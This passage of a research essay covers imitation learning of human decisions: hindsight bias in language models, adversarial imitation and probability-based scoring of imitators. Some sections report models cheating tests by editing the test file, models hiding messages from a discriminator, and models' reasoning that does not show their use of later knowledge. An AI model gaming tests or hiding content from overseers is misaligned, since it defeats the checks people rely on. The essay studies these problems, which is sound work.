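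Outcome bias can enter when people label demonstrations as good or bad. Suppose engineers ask reviewers to remove negligent decisions from a training set, and the reviewers judge as people did in the flood experiment. They would remove the city's decision 24 per cent of the time if they knew only what the city had known, but 57 per cent of the time if they also knew about the flood. The remaining records would contain too few decisions that were reasonable when made but turned out badly.

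The blog post recommends writing predictions down in advance. For imitation, that would mean recording the situation and the person's reasons before anyone knows the result. Explanations that people or models reconstruct later are a poor substitute.

### Forecasting the past

A language model may have read about an outcome during training, so leaving the outcome out of the prompt doesn't always withhold it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions could solve this problem. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023, when every question was still open. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known only after every model's training data had ended.

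If the models could obey the instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap. To check that the later questions weren't just harder, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. The two models performed about equally well on questions that were new to both.

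Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger gap than the others, yet 98.8 per cent of their written reasoning did not mention anything after the cutoff.

Even a date can be enough to make a language model use knowledge of later events. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data as published at the time and asked them to predict whether markets would rise or fall. It measured how much more often they predicted falls in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, than in 36 calm ones. Adding the date to otherwise undated data significantly widened this difference in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025. It had no significant effect in the three models from 2024 for which the effect could be measured. When the data carried a false date, the affected models' predictions tended to follow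 that date.

These two studies measure the probability of events. They matter for imitation because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may overestimate how many investors sold their shares the month before it.

Better prompts help to some extent. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that instructions to respect an earlier cutoff showed promise but had limitations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reported that prompts with a recall step worked better than asking directly or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The improvement was largest when the later knowledge was only causally related to the question. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes additional training instead.

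### Judging decisions and learning from them

Less is known about whether models judge decisions by their results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models and found much larger effects than in people. Developers often use models to score other models' work, and outcome bias in these judges could affect what the scored models learn. There seems to be no direct test of outcome bias in such judges, but *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a related problem, the influence of an earlier score on a judge. In the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

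Nakayashiki's own experiment shows how explaining a chance failure can lead to a bad decision. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could choose between two tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. A model read about a run in which the agent had picked the better tool but the tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson for next time. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool, with access to the log, the lesson and a report of the failure.

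Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time when it was given the lesson a model had written from the failure. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, the model still knew about the failure but chose the worse tool 0.4 per cent of the time, so knowing about the failure had little effect on its own.

The effect was about four times as large when the log did not state that failures were independent. In those cases, avoiding a tool that had just failed was not clearly a mistake, since the tool might have broken. In five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect was small at most. Telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the overall rate from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, lowered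 it to 3.1 per cent. All of these figures measure the quality of the model's own decisions, not how well it would predict someone else's.

### Predicting what someone would do

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to measuring an act probability. The models played fictional characters who lacked some fact that was in the prompt. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics mention in Spanish where somebody has hidden a mirror, and a companion asks the character what they were talking about. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place, so Zhang could correct for lucky guesses by subtracting how often a character mentioned the twin's fact.

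In 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above chance. For speech they could not hear, the rate was 72 points above chance. Yet most of the models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could hear and understand.

In another test, with four of these models, characters chose which of two places to search. Switching the hidden fact from the first place to the second made characters choose the second place more often, by 49 to 63 points. The characters had no access to the fact, so their choices should not have changed. The models therefore made a large error in the probability of an act, although the hidden fact was not an outcome and the characters were not real people.

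Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely made such mistakes when speaking as a character. But for some of them, the rate of mistakes depended on how the prompt presented the scene. When Zhang changed the format and wording but kept the same limits on what the character could hear, the rate rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The nearest evidence about real people comes from *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), in which a language model predicted how companies' chief financial officers had answered past surveys. The model was instructed not to use later information, and its prediction for the first quarter of 2020 showed no sign of the fall in optimism that came later with the pandemic. This suggests that the model followed the instruction, but it is only one episode, and the test does not compare predictions made with and without knowledge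 of the outcome.

A direct test would use decisions that many real people have faced, so that researchers know how often people chose each act. A model would estimate those frequencies without being told the outcome, after being told it, and after being told it but instructed to ignore it. No such test of language models seems to exist. The claim that models overestimate the probability of real people's acts when told the outcome therefore rests on the mathematics and on evidence from related tasks.

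### Ignoring a fact and not having it

A model that has to ignore a fact in its input must work out what it would have answered without that fact, which is unnecessary if engineers withhold it.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how knowing a person's race and gender, rather than an outcome, changes a model's decisions. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without these details. Including the details typically changed the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 47 for GPT-4.1. When the models were asked to answer as if they didn't know the details, their answers moved even further from those given without them, by factors of about 235 and 10,000 respectively.

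The same instruction partly reduced the models' average bias for or against particular groups, so someone who checked only the averages might have thought it was working even though individual answers got worse. Adding a version without the details to the same conversation and telling the model to consider only that version also left the answers further from the blind ones than giving no instruction did.

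Sending the question without those details to a fresh copy of the model worked. The models could do this themselves, but often didn't. When asked to answer as if it didn't know, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 35 per cent of cases, and 18 per cent of those requests still contained a gendered pronoun. It is safer for engineers to remove the information themselves. Zhang likewise found that giving a model only what its character could observe stopped the leaks and still let the character report what it had seen and heard.

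A fresh copy still has everything the original learned in training. To withhold that knowledge, developers have to train a model only on text written before a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. They removed traces of later handling, such as library stamps and web addresses. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers made almost entirely of words from the old texts, since answers written by a modern model would have brought in modern ideas. In their tests, date-limited models assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff than to earlier ones, whereas a modern model assigned about the same probabilities to events from all periods.

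Later information can still leak into such models. Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes as one of the largest, learned from text published before 1930, but Luo and colleagues report that it can name the US president in 1936. The shortage of old text also makes these models less capable. On a set of easy science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43 per cent, while a modern model with about half as many parameters scored 77 per cent. Unfamiliar modern wording in the questions may explain part of the difference.

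Prompting a modern model is cheaper, but it is not an adequate substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models did not write convincingly as people from the past when they were only prompted to. Even after researchers trained one further on period texts, readers could distinguish its writing from authentic period writing.

A cutoff date removes hindsight only about events after that date. TypewriterLM was trained on books that describe how the American Civil War ended, so it would have hindsight about a general's choice in 1862. A model with a cutoff in 1862 would avoid that problem, but its training data might include newspaper reports that the general never read. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as someone from the past would have, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. It warns that models trained on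 old text may still struggle to speak from any specific vantage point.

For recent decisions, Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. These would suit an imitator of investors, whose results depend on events that later became widely known. They would matter less for an imitator of the doctor, because a private individual's tumour is unlikely to appear in a language model's training text. For the doctor, the main task is to keep the outcome out of the patient's record.

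## How can adversarial training imitate a human without estimating a probability?

Once the outcome is removed from the record, the usual way to train the imitator is to score it by the probability it gave to the doctor's recorded act. That probability is often impractical to calculate if the imitator reasons before acting. *Adversarial training* avoids the calculation because the imitator only has to produce acts, which a second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish from the human's.

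Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method for generating pictures and other data, and compared the two models to counterfeiters and police. To imitate the doctor, training would repeat four steps:

1. The imitator receives a patient's situation and some random numbers, and produces an act. The random numbers let it treat identical patients differently, as the doctor does.
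2. The discriminator receives situations and acts, half from the doctor and half from the imitator. For each act it gives a probability D that the doctor chose it.
3. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase log D on the doctor's acts and log(1 − D) on the imitator's.
4. Training adjusts the imitator so that its acts receive a higher D.

No step of adversarial training requires the probability of an act. The imitator may be unable to calculate how likely it was to order a scan, which Goodfellow and colleagues count as a disadvantage. Engineers could still build a rough quantiliser from this imitator by drawing many acts and keeping the best, but they could not use it in the conservative imitator from the section on safety guarantees, which must compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same act.

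### The best discriminator

In a given situation, let p be the human's probability of an act and m the imitator's. The act then contributes

p log D + m log(1 − D)

to the discriminator's expected score. Raising D slightly changes this at the rate p/D − m/(1 − D). At the maximum the rate is zero, so

D = p / (p + m)

Suppose the doctor scans 10 per cent of tired patients and orders blood tests for the rest, while an untrained imitator scans 50 per cent. The best discriminator gives a scan a 0.1/0.6, or 17 per cent, chance of being the doctor's choice, and a blood test a 0.9/1.4, or 64 per cent, chance. The imitator can therefore improve its score by ordering fewer scans. If it scans only 5 per cent of patients, the chance for a scan rises to 67 per cent, and training pushes the scan rate back up.

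D is one half for an act only if p equals m, so it is one half for every act only if the imitator takes each act exactly as often as the human does. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that matching the human in this way is the imitator's only optimum. A discriminator that always answers one half scores −log 4, whatever the imitator does. The best discriminator exceeds that score by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only if they are identical, so the imitator minimizes the best discriminator's score only by matching the human. The proof that training reaches this optimum assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator becomes optimal again after every change to the imitator. In their experiments, they instead alternated single training steps between the two networks.

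The formula also gives D/(1 − D) = p/m, so a good discriminator estimates the ratio of the human's rate of taking an act to the imitator's, but not either rate itself. If the imitator takes an act 1,000 times too often, D is about 0.001. Such errors can still persist when the act is rare. If the human's true rate is one in a million and the imitator's is one in a thousand, spotting the act raises the discriminator's score by only about 0.001 bits per pair of examples. Ordinary training penalises the same error about as weakly, by 0.0014 bits.

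### How hindsight can return

The imitator can't use hindsight in this game because it acts before it is given the doctor's act or the result. A model that explains a scan already ordered can search for a memory of a lost patient that makes the scan look natural, but the imitator has to produce a train of thought without being given the act it should lead to. If its thoughts include lost patients too often, it orders too many scans, and the discriminator gives those scans a lower score.

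The discriminator receives the act as input, and engineers might also give it the result. This is harmless if each result followed from the act shown with it and the doctor had no relevant information that the imitator lacks. In the constructed case where a scan leads to a catch 90 per cent of the time, the doctor produces "scan, then catch" with probability 0.9p and the imitator with probability 0.9m. The 0.9 cancels, so D is still p/(p + m).

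Suppose instead that engineers take the results from the doctor's records and show the discriminator the same result whichever act it is judging. The doctor had scanned 50 per cent of the patients whose tumours the hospital caught and 1.2 per cent of the rest. The imitator can't know which group a patient is in, so no policy makes D one half everywhere. Against a perfect discriminator, its best compromise is to scan about 4.3 per cent of patients, less than half the doctor's rate of 10 per cent. The rate is this low because scanning is so unlike the doctor's behaviour in the cases with a missed tumour.

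A result can also reveal something that only the doctor noticed. In the example of the swelling under the ribs, the doctor scanned 34 per cent of patients with tumours and 7.3 per cent of the others. If the discriminator knows who had a tumour and the imitator has only the chart, the imitator's best scan rate is about 9.1 per cent, again below the doctor's actual rate of 10 per cent.

A latent variable can also give the imitator hindsight. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies driver imitators that developers use to test self-driving cars in simulation. Some of these imitators first draw a "type", a latent variable meant to represent a driver's goal or style. During training, another network infers the type from the route the recorded driver went on to take. But that route also reveals things the driver did not control, such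 as when a traffic light turned green.

In a simplified example from Igl and colleagues, a light is red half the time and drivers nearly always obey it. The type can store whether the driver stopped, so the imitator can reproduce every record perfectly while ignoring the light. In use, the types are random, so the imitator does the wrong thing at half of all lights. If the type stored only whether the driver was paying attention, the imitator would still have to use the light and would behave correctly. Igl and colleagues prove that an imitator that relies on types for facts about its surroundings will respond to those surroundings less than real drivers do.

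The remedy is to draw some types at random during training, as happens in use, and to train on those attempts with the discriminator alone, because no recorded route corresponds to them. It was tested on a collection of 487,000 nine-second segments of real driving, 1.16 per cent of which contained a collision. The imitator whose types always came from the future collided in 35.08 per cent of segments, even though it also had a discriminator. Including random types reduced this to 4.2 per cent. Adversarial training therefore prevents this error only if the imitator trains with the information it will have in use.

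### Differences the discriminator misses

The proof assumes that the discriminator finds every difference between the human and the imitator. Jessica Taylor's page on Arbital gives one case where this is realistic and one where it isn't. If humans always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the discriminator can identify the imitator by checking each grid. But if humans produce photographs of cat drawings, the imitator might produce similar photographs with messages hidden in them. A discriminator that can't detect the messages will assign a probability of one half to the picture being human-made, although no human would make such a picture. The game neither rewards nor penalises the imitator for hiding a message. Scoring the imitator by the likelihood of the human's answers avoids this problem.

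In a 2016 MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor asked how much smarter the discriminator would have to be than the imitator. She noted that embedding a secret message might take only moderately more work as the message grows, while detecting it takes exponentially more.

The Sudoku case may overstate how well this works when the discriminator has to learn how to check answers. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to repair faulty programs, using a discriminator that compared its repairs with those of human programmers. When the discriminator was the only source of reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its repairs were no more accurate. The discriminator had learned what human repairs look like but not how to recognise which repairs work.

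A discriminator can also rely on differences that don't matter. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories rose and fell during training. They got better results by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. If this discriminator outputs one half for every story, that shows only that the descriptions of the model's stories match those of the human stories.

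### Missing behaviours

Adversarial imitators tend to reproduce only some of what people do. Suppose an imitator of the doctor orders a blood test for everyone. Each test gets a D of 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent, and even the best discriminator can tell the imitator from the doctor only 55 per cent of the time. A likelihood score would penalise the imitator without limit for giving zero probability to scans, which the doctor sometimes orders. In adversarial training, the imitator would be rewarded for ordering a scan, because the discriminator would be certain that it came from the doctor, but an imitator that never orders one never receives that reward.

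Goodfellow and colleagues warned of an extreme case, in which an imitator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator can turn many different random inputs into the same output. Igl and colleagues tested a milder case with an expert who approached one of two moving targets, choosing the first target 75 per cent of the time. A standard adversarial imitator followed the targets better than cloning did, but reproduced the expert's preference much less accurately than Igl and colleagues' own method did.

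An imitator may also be unable to represent everything the human does. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) reports a small experiment in which a teacher's choices clustered around several of ten possible outputs, while the student could form only one cluster. Ordinary training spread the student's choices across all ten, including outputs the teacher seldom chose. Adversarial training concentrated the student's choices on a part of the teacher's range that the student could match.

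This tendency makes an imitator safer if it leaves out a harmful act, but more dangerous if it leaves out the doctor's occasional decision to stop and call a colleague.

### When the machine cannot match the person

Christiano argued in Arbital's *Against mimicry* that a machine unable to match a person exactly has no clear target to imitate. In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, taking about three seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over much as a person would.

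The trainer wants the robot to succeed slowly, but the person never takes ten seconds, so a slow success has p = 0 and D = 0. For a robot that always fails, D is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 per cent. The robot therefore gets its best score by failing every time. Christiano points out that the robot would also fail every time if the aim were to minimise the KL divergence between its behaviour and the person's, or to maximise the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing.

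In an example on Arbital, a human player sometimes collects a star that the machine can't learn to collect. The discriminator may learn that any player who collects a star is human. The machine then concentrates on trying to collect stars and scores badly, although it could have matched the human's score in other ways.

Christiano proposes, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, solving this by having the human adapt to the machine. The human must always complete the task but otherwise tries to be mistaken for the machine. The person would stack the blocks slowly, and the player would ignore the stars. A machine can learn a task this way only if it and the human can both do it in ways the discriminator can't tell apart. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine learns nothing, even though both can move.

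His procedure guards against hindsight once the machine is in use. Occasionally the system pauses before the machine's act takes effect. The human and the discriminator study the situation without seeing that act, and the human independently chooses an act. The discriminator sees both acts only after the human has chosen, and then guesses which one is the human's.

Cohen, who helped design the conservative imitator, replied that it is enough to predict the human's acts well. Like good statistical prediction, this would minimise the KL divergence in the other direction, from the human's policy to the imitator's. He accepted that an imitator that has too little data or predicts badly could fail as the robot does, but said a good one would learn every human ability it is capable of learning. In his view, wanting it to complete the task regardless was just wanting a more capable AI that is also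 safe. He thought a compromise would do no better than plain imitation.

Cohen's reply gives a predictor a clear target, because a system that has watched the person can predict a quick success with 95 per cent probability, whatever its own arm can do. But the difficulty returns when the robot has to carry out the prediction. The reply is more convincing for text, where a model that can predict a word can also write it. Even there, the model may lack the necessary skill. Suppose people solve a hard Sudoku 95 per cent of the time and otherwise give up. A model that can't solve it but has learned how people respond would give up 5 per cent of the time and usually write a plausible but wrong grid. An adversarial imitator trained against a discriminator that checks grids would always give up, which doesn't solve the puzzle either but at least misleads nobody.

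Having the person act more like the machine is a problem for anyone who wants to know what people ordinarily do, because the machine then copies that altered behaviour. Another solution is to withhold the difference between them from the discriminator. If the discriminator isn't given the time the stacking took, it can't distinguish slow successes from quick ones, and the robot can match the person's 95 per cent success rate. But this requires someone to decide in advance that speed doesn't matter.

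### From simulated robots to language models

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the game to long series of acts. Its discriminator classifies pairs of a situation and an act, including situations that the imitator's own earlier acts caused. This addresses the main weakness of behavioural cloning, which gives the imitator no practice in such situations. An imitator that produces each pair as often as the human does also matches the human's act probabilities, because P(a|s) is the frequency of the pair divided by the frequency of the situation.

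The adversarial method was tested on nine simulated control tasks, with trained programs in place of human experts. On the harder tasks it nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. It equalled the expert at controlling a humanoid figure, where cloning never got above 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from rewards. These results measure how well the imitators performed, not whether they made each choice as often as the experts did.

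Many variants of the method have since appeared. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, warns that small changes in the discriminator's output can cause very large changes in the imitator. Researchers have still applied the method to new kinds of systems. *TAD* (2026) uses it to train robot controllers on a fixed set of recordings from a more capable controller. *Limitation Learning* (2025) trained an imitator and a discriminator on film dialogue to find harmful replies that a conversational model might produce.

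Training language models is now a major use of adversarial imitation. Ye and colleagues used it to train smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its answers alone, since its developer does not release its probabilities. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to 500 test questions. Adversarial training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. Ordinary training on the same answers raised it only to 50.6, although the resulting model's answers shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's.

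Ye and colleagues also tried training the discriminator first and then leaving it unchanged. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it with very long answers. When both models trained together, this did not happen in thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also trains the discriminator on the student's old answers. Christiano had recommended something similar on Arbital, because if the discriminator responds only to the imitator's latest strategy, the two can keep cycling through the same strategies.

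*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used the game to teach a model reasoning from experts' final answers, with no record of how the experts reached them. The discriminator sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question and tries to pick the expert's. As the model's answers become more like the expert's, the discriminator can only guess, as the formula predicts. These random verdicts made training unstable, and letting the discriminator declare a tie helped considerably.

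The method improved on the alternatives by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 on harder mathematics. In poetry, the share of its poems that a judging model preferred to the expert's rose by 19.1 points. One alternative had a model explain each expert answer after seeing it, then trained on those explanations. This is the second kind of hindsight, so its worse results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of hindsight, because the winning method also let the model practise and learn from rewards.

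Damani and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence about human writing. Their full method multiplies the discriminator's D by a score for success, so an answer has to succeed as well as look human. In program repair, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, with edits about as small as people's. In story writing, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Training for wins alone raised the win rate slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human ones. The full method and training with the discriminator alone both stayed closer to the mix found in human stories, whereas ordinary training on those stories moved the model further from it.

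In another experiment, models were given arithmetic problems with a flaw that let them pass by altering the test file. The demonstrations came from another AI model, and 10 per cent of them cheated this way. Models trained first on the demonstrations and then on passing the test cheated more than 96 per cent of the time. With the discriminator, the rate was 1 per cent. A faithful imitator would have cheated 10 per cent of the time, although developers would welcome the lower rate.

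## How can a model be scored in hindsight without being biased by it?

A discriminator can judge an imitator's acts without knowing how probable they were. Retrodiction, the other approach on Arbital, needs one probability per case. The imitator first assigns a probability to every answer the human might give. The grader looks up the human's actual answer only after these probabilities are fixed, and the imitator's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer.

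Knowing what a doctor did doesn't bias the grader's score if an imitator of the doctor has already committed to its probabilities. Suppose the imitator gave 90 per cent to a blood test, 9 per cent to a scan and 1 per cent to surgery. If the doctor ordered a scan, the grader uses the 9 per cent to score the imitator.

Committing beforehand matters because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. The imitator could have given the scan 50 per cent, but only by taking 41 percentage points from the other acts, which would lower its score on nearly every patient who got a blood test. Ratings made afterwards don't have to add up to 100 per cent. A model that explains each act after seeing it might rate the scan 80 per cent likely, the blood test 95 per cent and surgery 60 per cent, and justify each rating convincingly. If those ratings counted as probabilities, a model could get a perfect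 score by rating every act 100 per cent likely.

The logarithm makes honest probabilities the best strategy. Let p(a) be the human's probability of each act and m(a) the imitator's. On average, the imitator scores below a perfect one by

sum over a of p(a) × log(p(a) / m(a))

This is the KL divergence from the section on safety guarantees. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Squared error also rewards honest probabilities, but calculating it requires the probabilities of all the answers the human did not give, and there are far too many possible written answers for that. The logarithmic score requires only the probability of the answer the human gave.

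People find this kind of scoring hard to do in their heads. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives the example of someone who predicts at 8:00 that a journey will end by 9:00, but it ends at 9:15. To learn from the error, the person has to recall what they knew and thought at 8:00 and work out what they should have predicted then. The post suggests that few people do this, and cites hindsight bias as evidence. Software can do it easily because it can store the 8:00 prediction and the calculation behind it.

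### Two thoughts and one scan

If the imitator lists its probabilities, the grader can look up the probability of an act. If the imitator reaches its acts through hidden trains of thought, the probability is just as fixed, but the grader has to work it out. In a constructed example, the doctor sees a tired patient and either remembers a patient who died (thought A) or thinks that nothing seems unusual (thought B). A thought's *prior* is its probability before anyone knows what the doctor did.

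| | Prior | Probability of a scan after this thought | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought A | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Thought B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Total | | | 0.00899 |

The act probability is 0.00899, so this doctor scans about 9 such patients in 1,000.

Suppose a judge learns that the doctor ordered a scan and infers what the doctor was probably thinking. Thought A accounts for 0.008 of the act probability of 0.00899, so the judge correctly gives it a probability of 89 per cent. The judge then uses these updated probabilities to calculate how likely a scan was, and gets 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.001, or about 0.71, which is 79 times the act probability. The estimate is too high because the judge took the rarity of thought A into account when inferring what the doctor was thinking, but not when rating the act.

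The figure of 0.71 is the chance of a second scan if an identical patient came in while the doctor still had the same thought in mind, whereas the act probability is for a patient who comes in on an ordinary day.

Knowing an outcome can raise or lower an estimate, but this error can only raise it. The judge's figure is the average of the squared probabilities in the third column divided by the average of the probabilities, with both averages weighted by the priors. This ratio can't be less than the average probability. The same judge would rate the decision not to scan at 0.997, so the two ratings add up to 1.71 instead of 1.

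### Weighting a guess by its prior

Importance sampling lets the grader use the act to find likely thoughts without making the judge's mistake. The grader guesses a thought z, choosing each with some probability q(z) that may depend on the act, and gives the guess a weight:

weight = prior of z × probability of the act after z / q(z)

Averaged over many guesses, the weight equals the act probability. The grader guesses each thought z with probability q(z), which cancels the q(z) in the weight and leaves the products in the table. Guessing thought A more often therefore doesn't bias the average, because it reduces A's weight by the same factor. The method only requires that every thought that could lead to the act has some chance of being guessed.

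| Chance of guessing A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Average weight | Probability implied by the average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the prior) | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.00899 | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.00198 | 0.00899 | 0.0056 |
| 89% (the true probability after a scan) | 0.00899 | 0.00899 | 0.00899 | 0.00899 |
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.099 | 0.00899 | 0.0083 |

All four ways of guessing give the right probability on average, but they differ in how many guesses they need. Hindsight can reduce that number by showing the grader which thoughts probably led to the act. A grader that ignores the act and guesses from the prior has a 37 per cent chance of missing thought A in 100 tries, and would then estimate the probability of a scan at 0.001, nine times too low. A grader that infers the thought perfectly gets the exact answer from a single guess.

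Arbital suggests that importance sampling may be a good general theory of retrodiction. Its practical examples are variational autoencoders and approximate model counting, which estimates how many combinations of hidden choices would produce a given result.

### The variational bound

A *variational autoencoder*, which Kingma and Welling described in 2013, uses this calculation for training. One network estimates the hidden thought from the act, and another produces an act from a thought. Engineers train both to increase the average logarithm of the weight. Taylor and colleagues called this a particularly promising approach to imitation.

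The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms of several numbers is never more than the logarithm of their average. This is called Jensen's inequality. The average weight is P(a|s), so

average of log(weight) ≤ log P(a|s)

*RAVR* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, derives the bound the same way, by multiplying and dividing by the probability of guessing each line of reasoning and then applying Jensen's inequality. As the last column of the table shows, the probability implied by the average logarithm never exceeds 0.00899, however the grader guesses. A single guess can still give too high an estimate, such as the weight of 0.016. But the weights are never negative and average 0.00899, so the chance that one is more than k times too high is at most 1/k.

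The average logarithm of the weight is also equal to

average of log(probability of the act after z) − KL divergence of the guesses from the prior

The first term measures how well the guessed thoughts explain the act, which is all the judge considered. The second penalizes guessing thoughts that were improbable beforehand. If the grader always guesses thought A, the memory of the lost patient, the penalty is log(1/0.01) and the bound is log(0.008). The scan therefore had a probability of at least 0.008. The remaining 0.00099 comes from scans that the doctor orders without that memory.

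*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to tighten the bound by averaging the weights of several guesses before taking the logarithm. If each guess has a 50 per cent chance of being A, using two guesses raises the implied probability from 0.0056 to 0.0071, and using more brings it closer to 0.00899.

This grading measures the probability the model gave the act, which can differ from the doctor's probability of taking it. An imitator whose reasoning mentions the lost patient in half of all cases gives the scan a probability of 0.4, and a perfect grader will report that number. That probability lowers the imitator's score on the 991 patients in 1,000 whom the doctor doesn't scan. If the grader errs, it usually reports too low a probability, which is the safer error for systems that limit an act according to how often people take it.

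### When the thought can't be recovered from the act

Guessing the thoughts behind an act can be far harder than performing the act. Suppose a person secretly picks two prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and publishes their product. A program can imitate this perfectly by picking two primes at random and multiplying them. To score the program by importance sampling, the grader has to guess which primes the person picked, and every wrong pair has a weight of zero. *Generating Random Factored Numbers, Easily* (2016) describes a similar asymmetry. It presents a way to generate random numbers together with their prime factors, because no efficient method is known for factoring a number generated without them.

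Taylor and colleagues describe this as a fairly strict limitation. Variational autoencoders can efficiently imitate a human only with "reversible" algorithms, whereas an adversarial imitator can in principle use any algorithm. For retrodiction, nobody has a guarantee that a task that is easy to imitate is also easy to score.

The limit doesn't matter when there are only a few possible acts. The grader can run the imitator about 11,000 times on the same tired patient, count the scans, and get the 0.00899 to within about 10 per cent without inferring any thoughts. Counting fails for long written answers because each one is practically unique. Summing over every possible thought doesn't work either because, as the textbook chapter *Learning Invertible Generative Models* explains, the exact sum can have exponentially many terms. For example, 100 hidden yes-or-no facts give 2^100 combinations.

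Taylor and colleagues ask whether adding the right information could make such tasks reversible. It can in the example of the primes, where giving the grader the two primes removes the difficulty. Similarly, a doctor could write down the reasons for a scan when ordering it. This changes the task slightly, because the imitator must then predict the notes too, and a doctor who has to give reasons may decide differently.

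Training on the bound also favours thoughts that are easy to infer from acts, whether or not people think that way. If two imitators give every act the same probability, the one whose thoughts are easier to infer from its acts gets the higher score.

### What a poor score means

A low score can come from a bad imitator or from a human who is hard to predict. Even an imitator with exactly the right probabilities for the doctor in the example loses 6.8 bits whenever the doctor orders a scan, and 0.074 bits per patient on average. If another imitator loses 0.2 bits per patient on a different doctor, we can't tell whether it is perfect or poor without knowing how unpredictable that doctor is, which is part of what the imitator was supposed to learn.

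Arbital gives Sudoku as a case where this matters. Suppose an imitator can't solve a puzzle, so it spreads its probability over about a million possible grids and loses 20 bits. A perfect imitator of someone who writes down 20 coin tosses also loses 20 bits, so the logarithmic score alone is the same for both.

With a variational autoencoder, a low score might also come from the network that guesses the thoughts. The imitator's probabilities are right in every row of the table, but a grader that guessed from the prior would report 0.0011 instead of 0.00899. Comparing two imitators on the same cases avoids part of the problem, because the human's unpredictability affects both equally. The comparison shows which imitator scores higher, but not whether either is good enough.

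### Exact probabilities, one word at a time

Language models removed much of this difficulty for written answers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word), and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the question and the words before it. If a model gives "order" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of the doctor's note, then "a" 0.6 and "scan" 0.3, the probability of "order a scan" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009. A grader can calculate the exact probability the model gives to a 1,000-word answer, even if nobody ever writes that answer again.

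Ordinary training on human text is already retrodiction of this kind, so it avoids the judge's mistake. The network doesn't have to recover the thinking behind the text, because it computes a probability directly from the earlier words.

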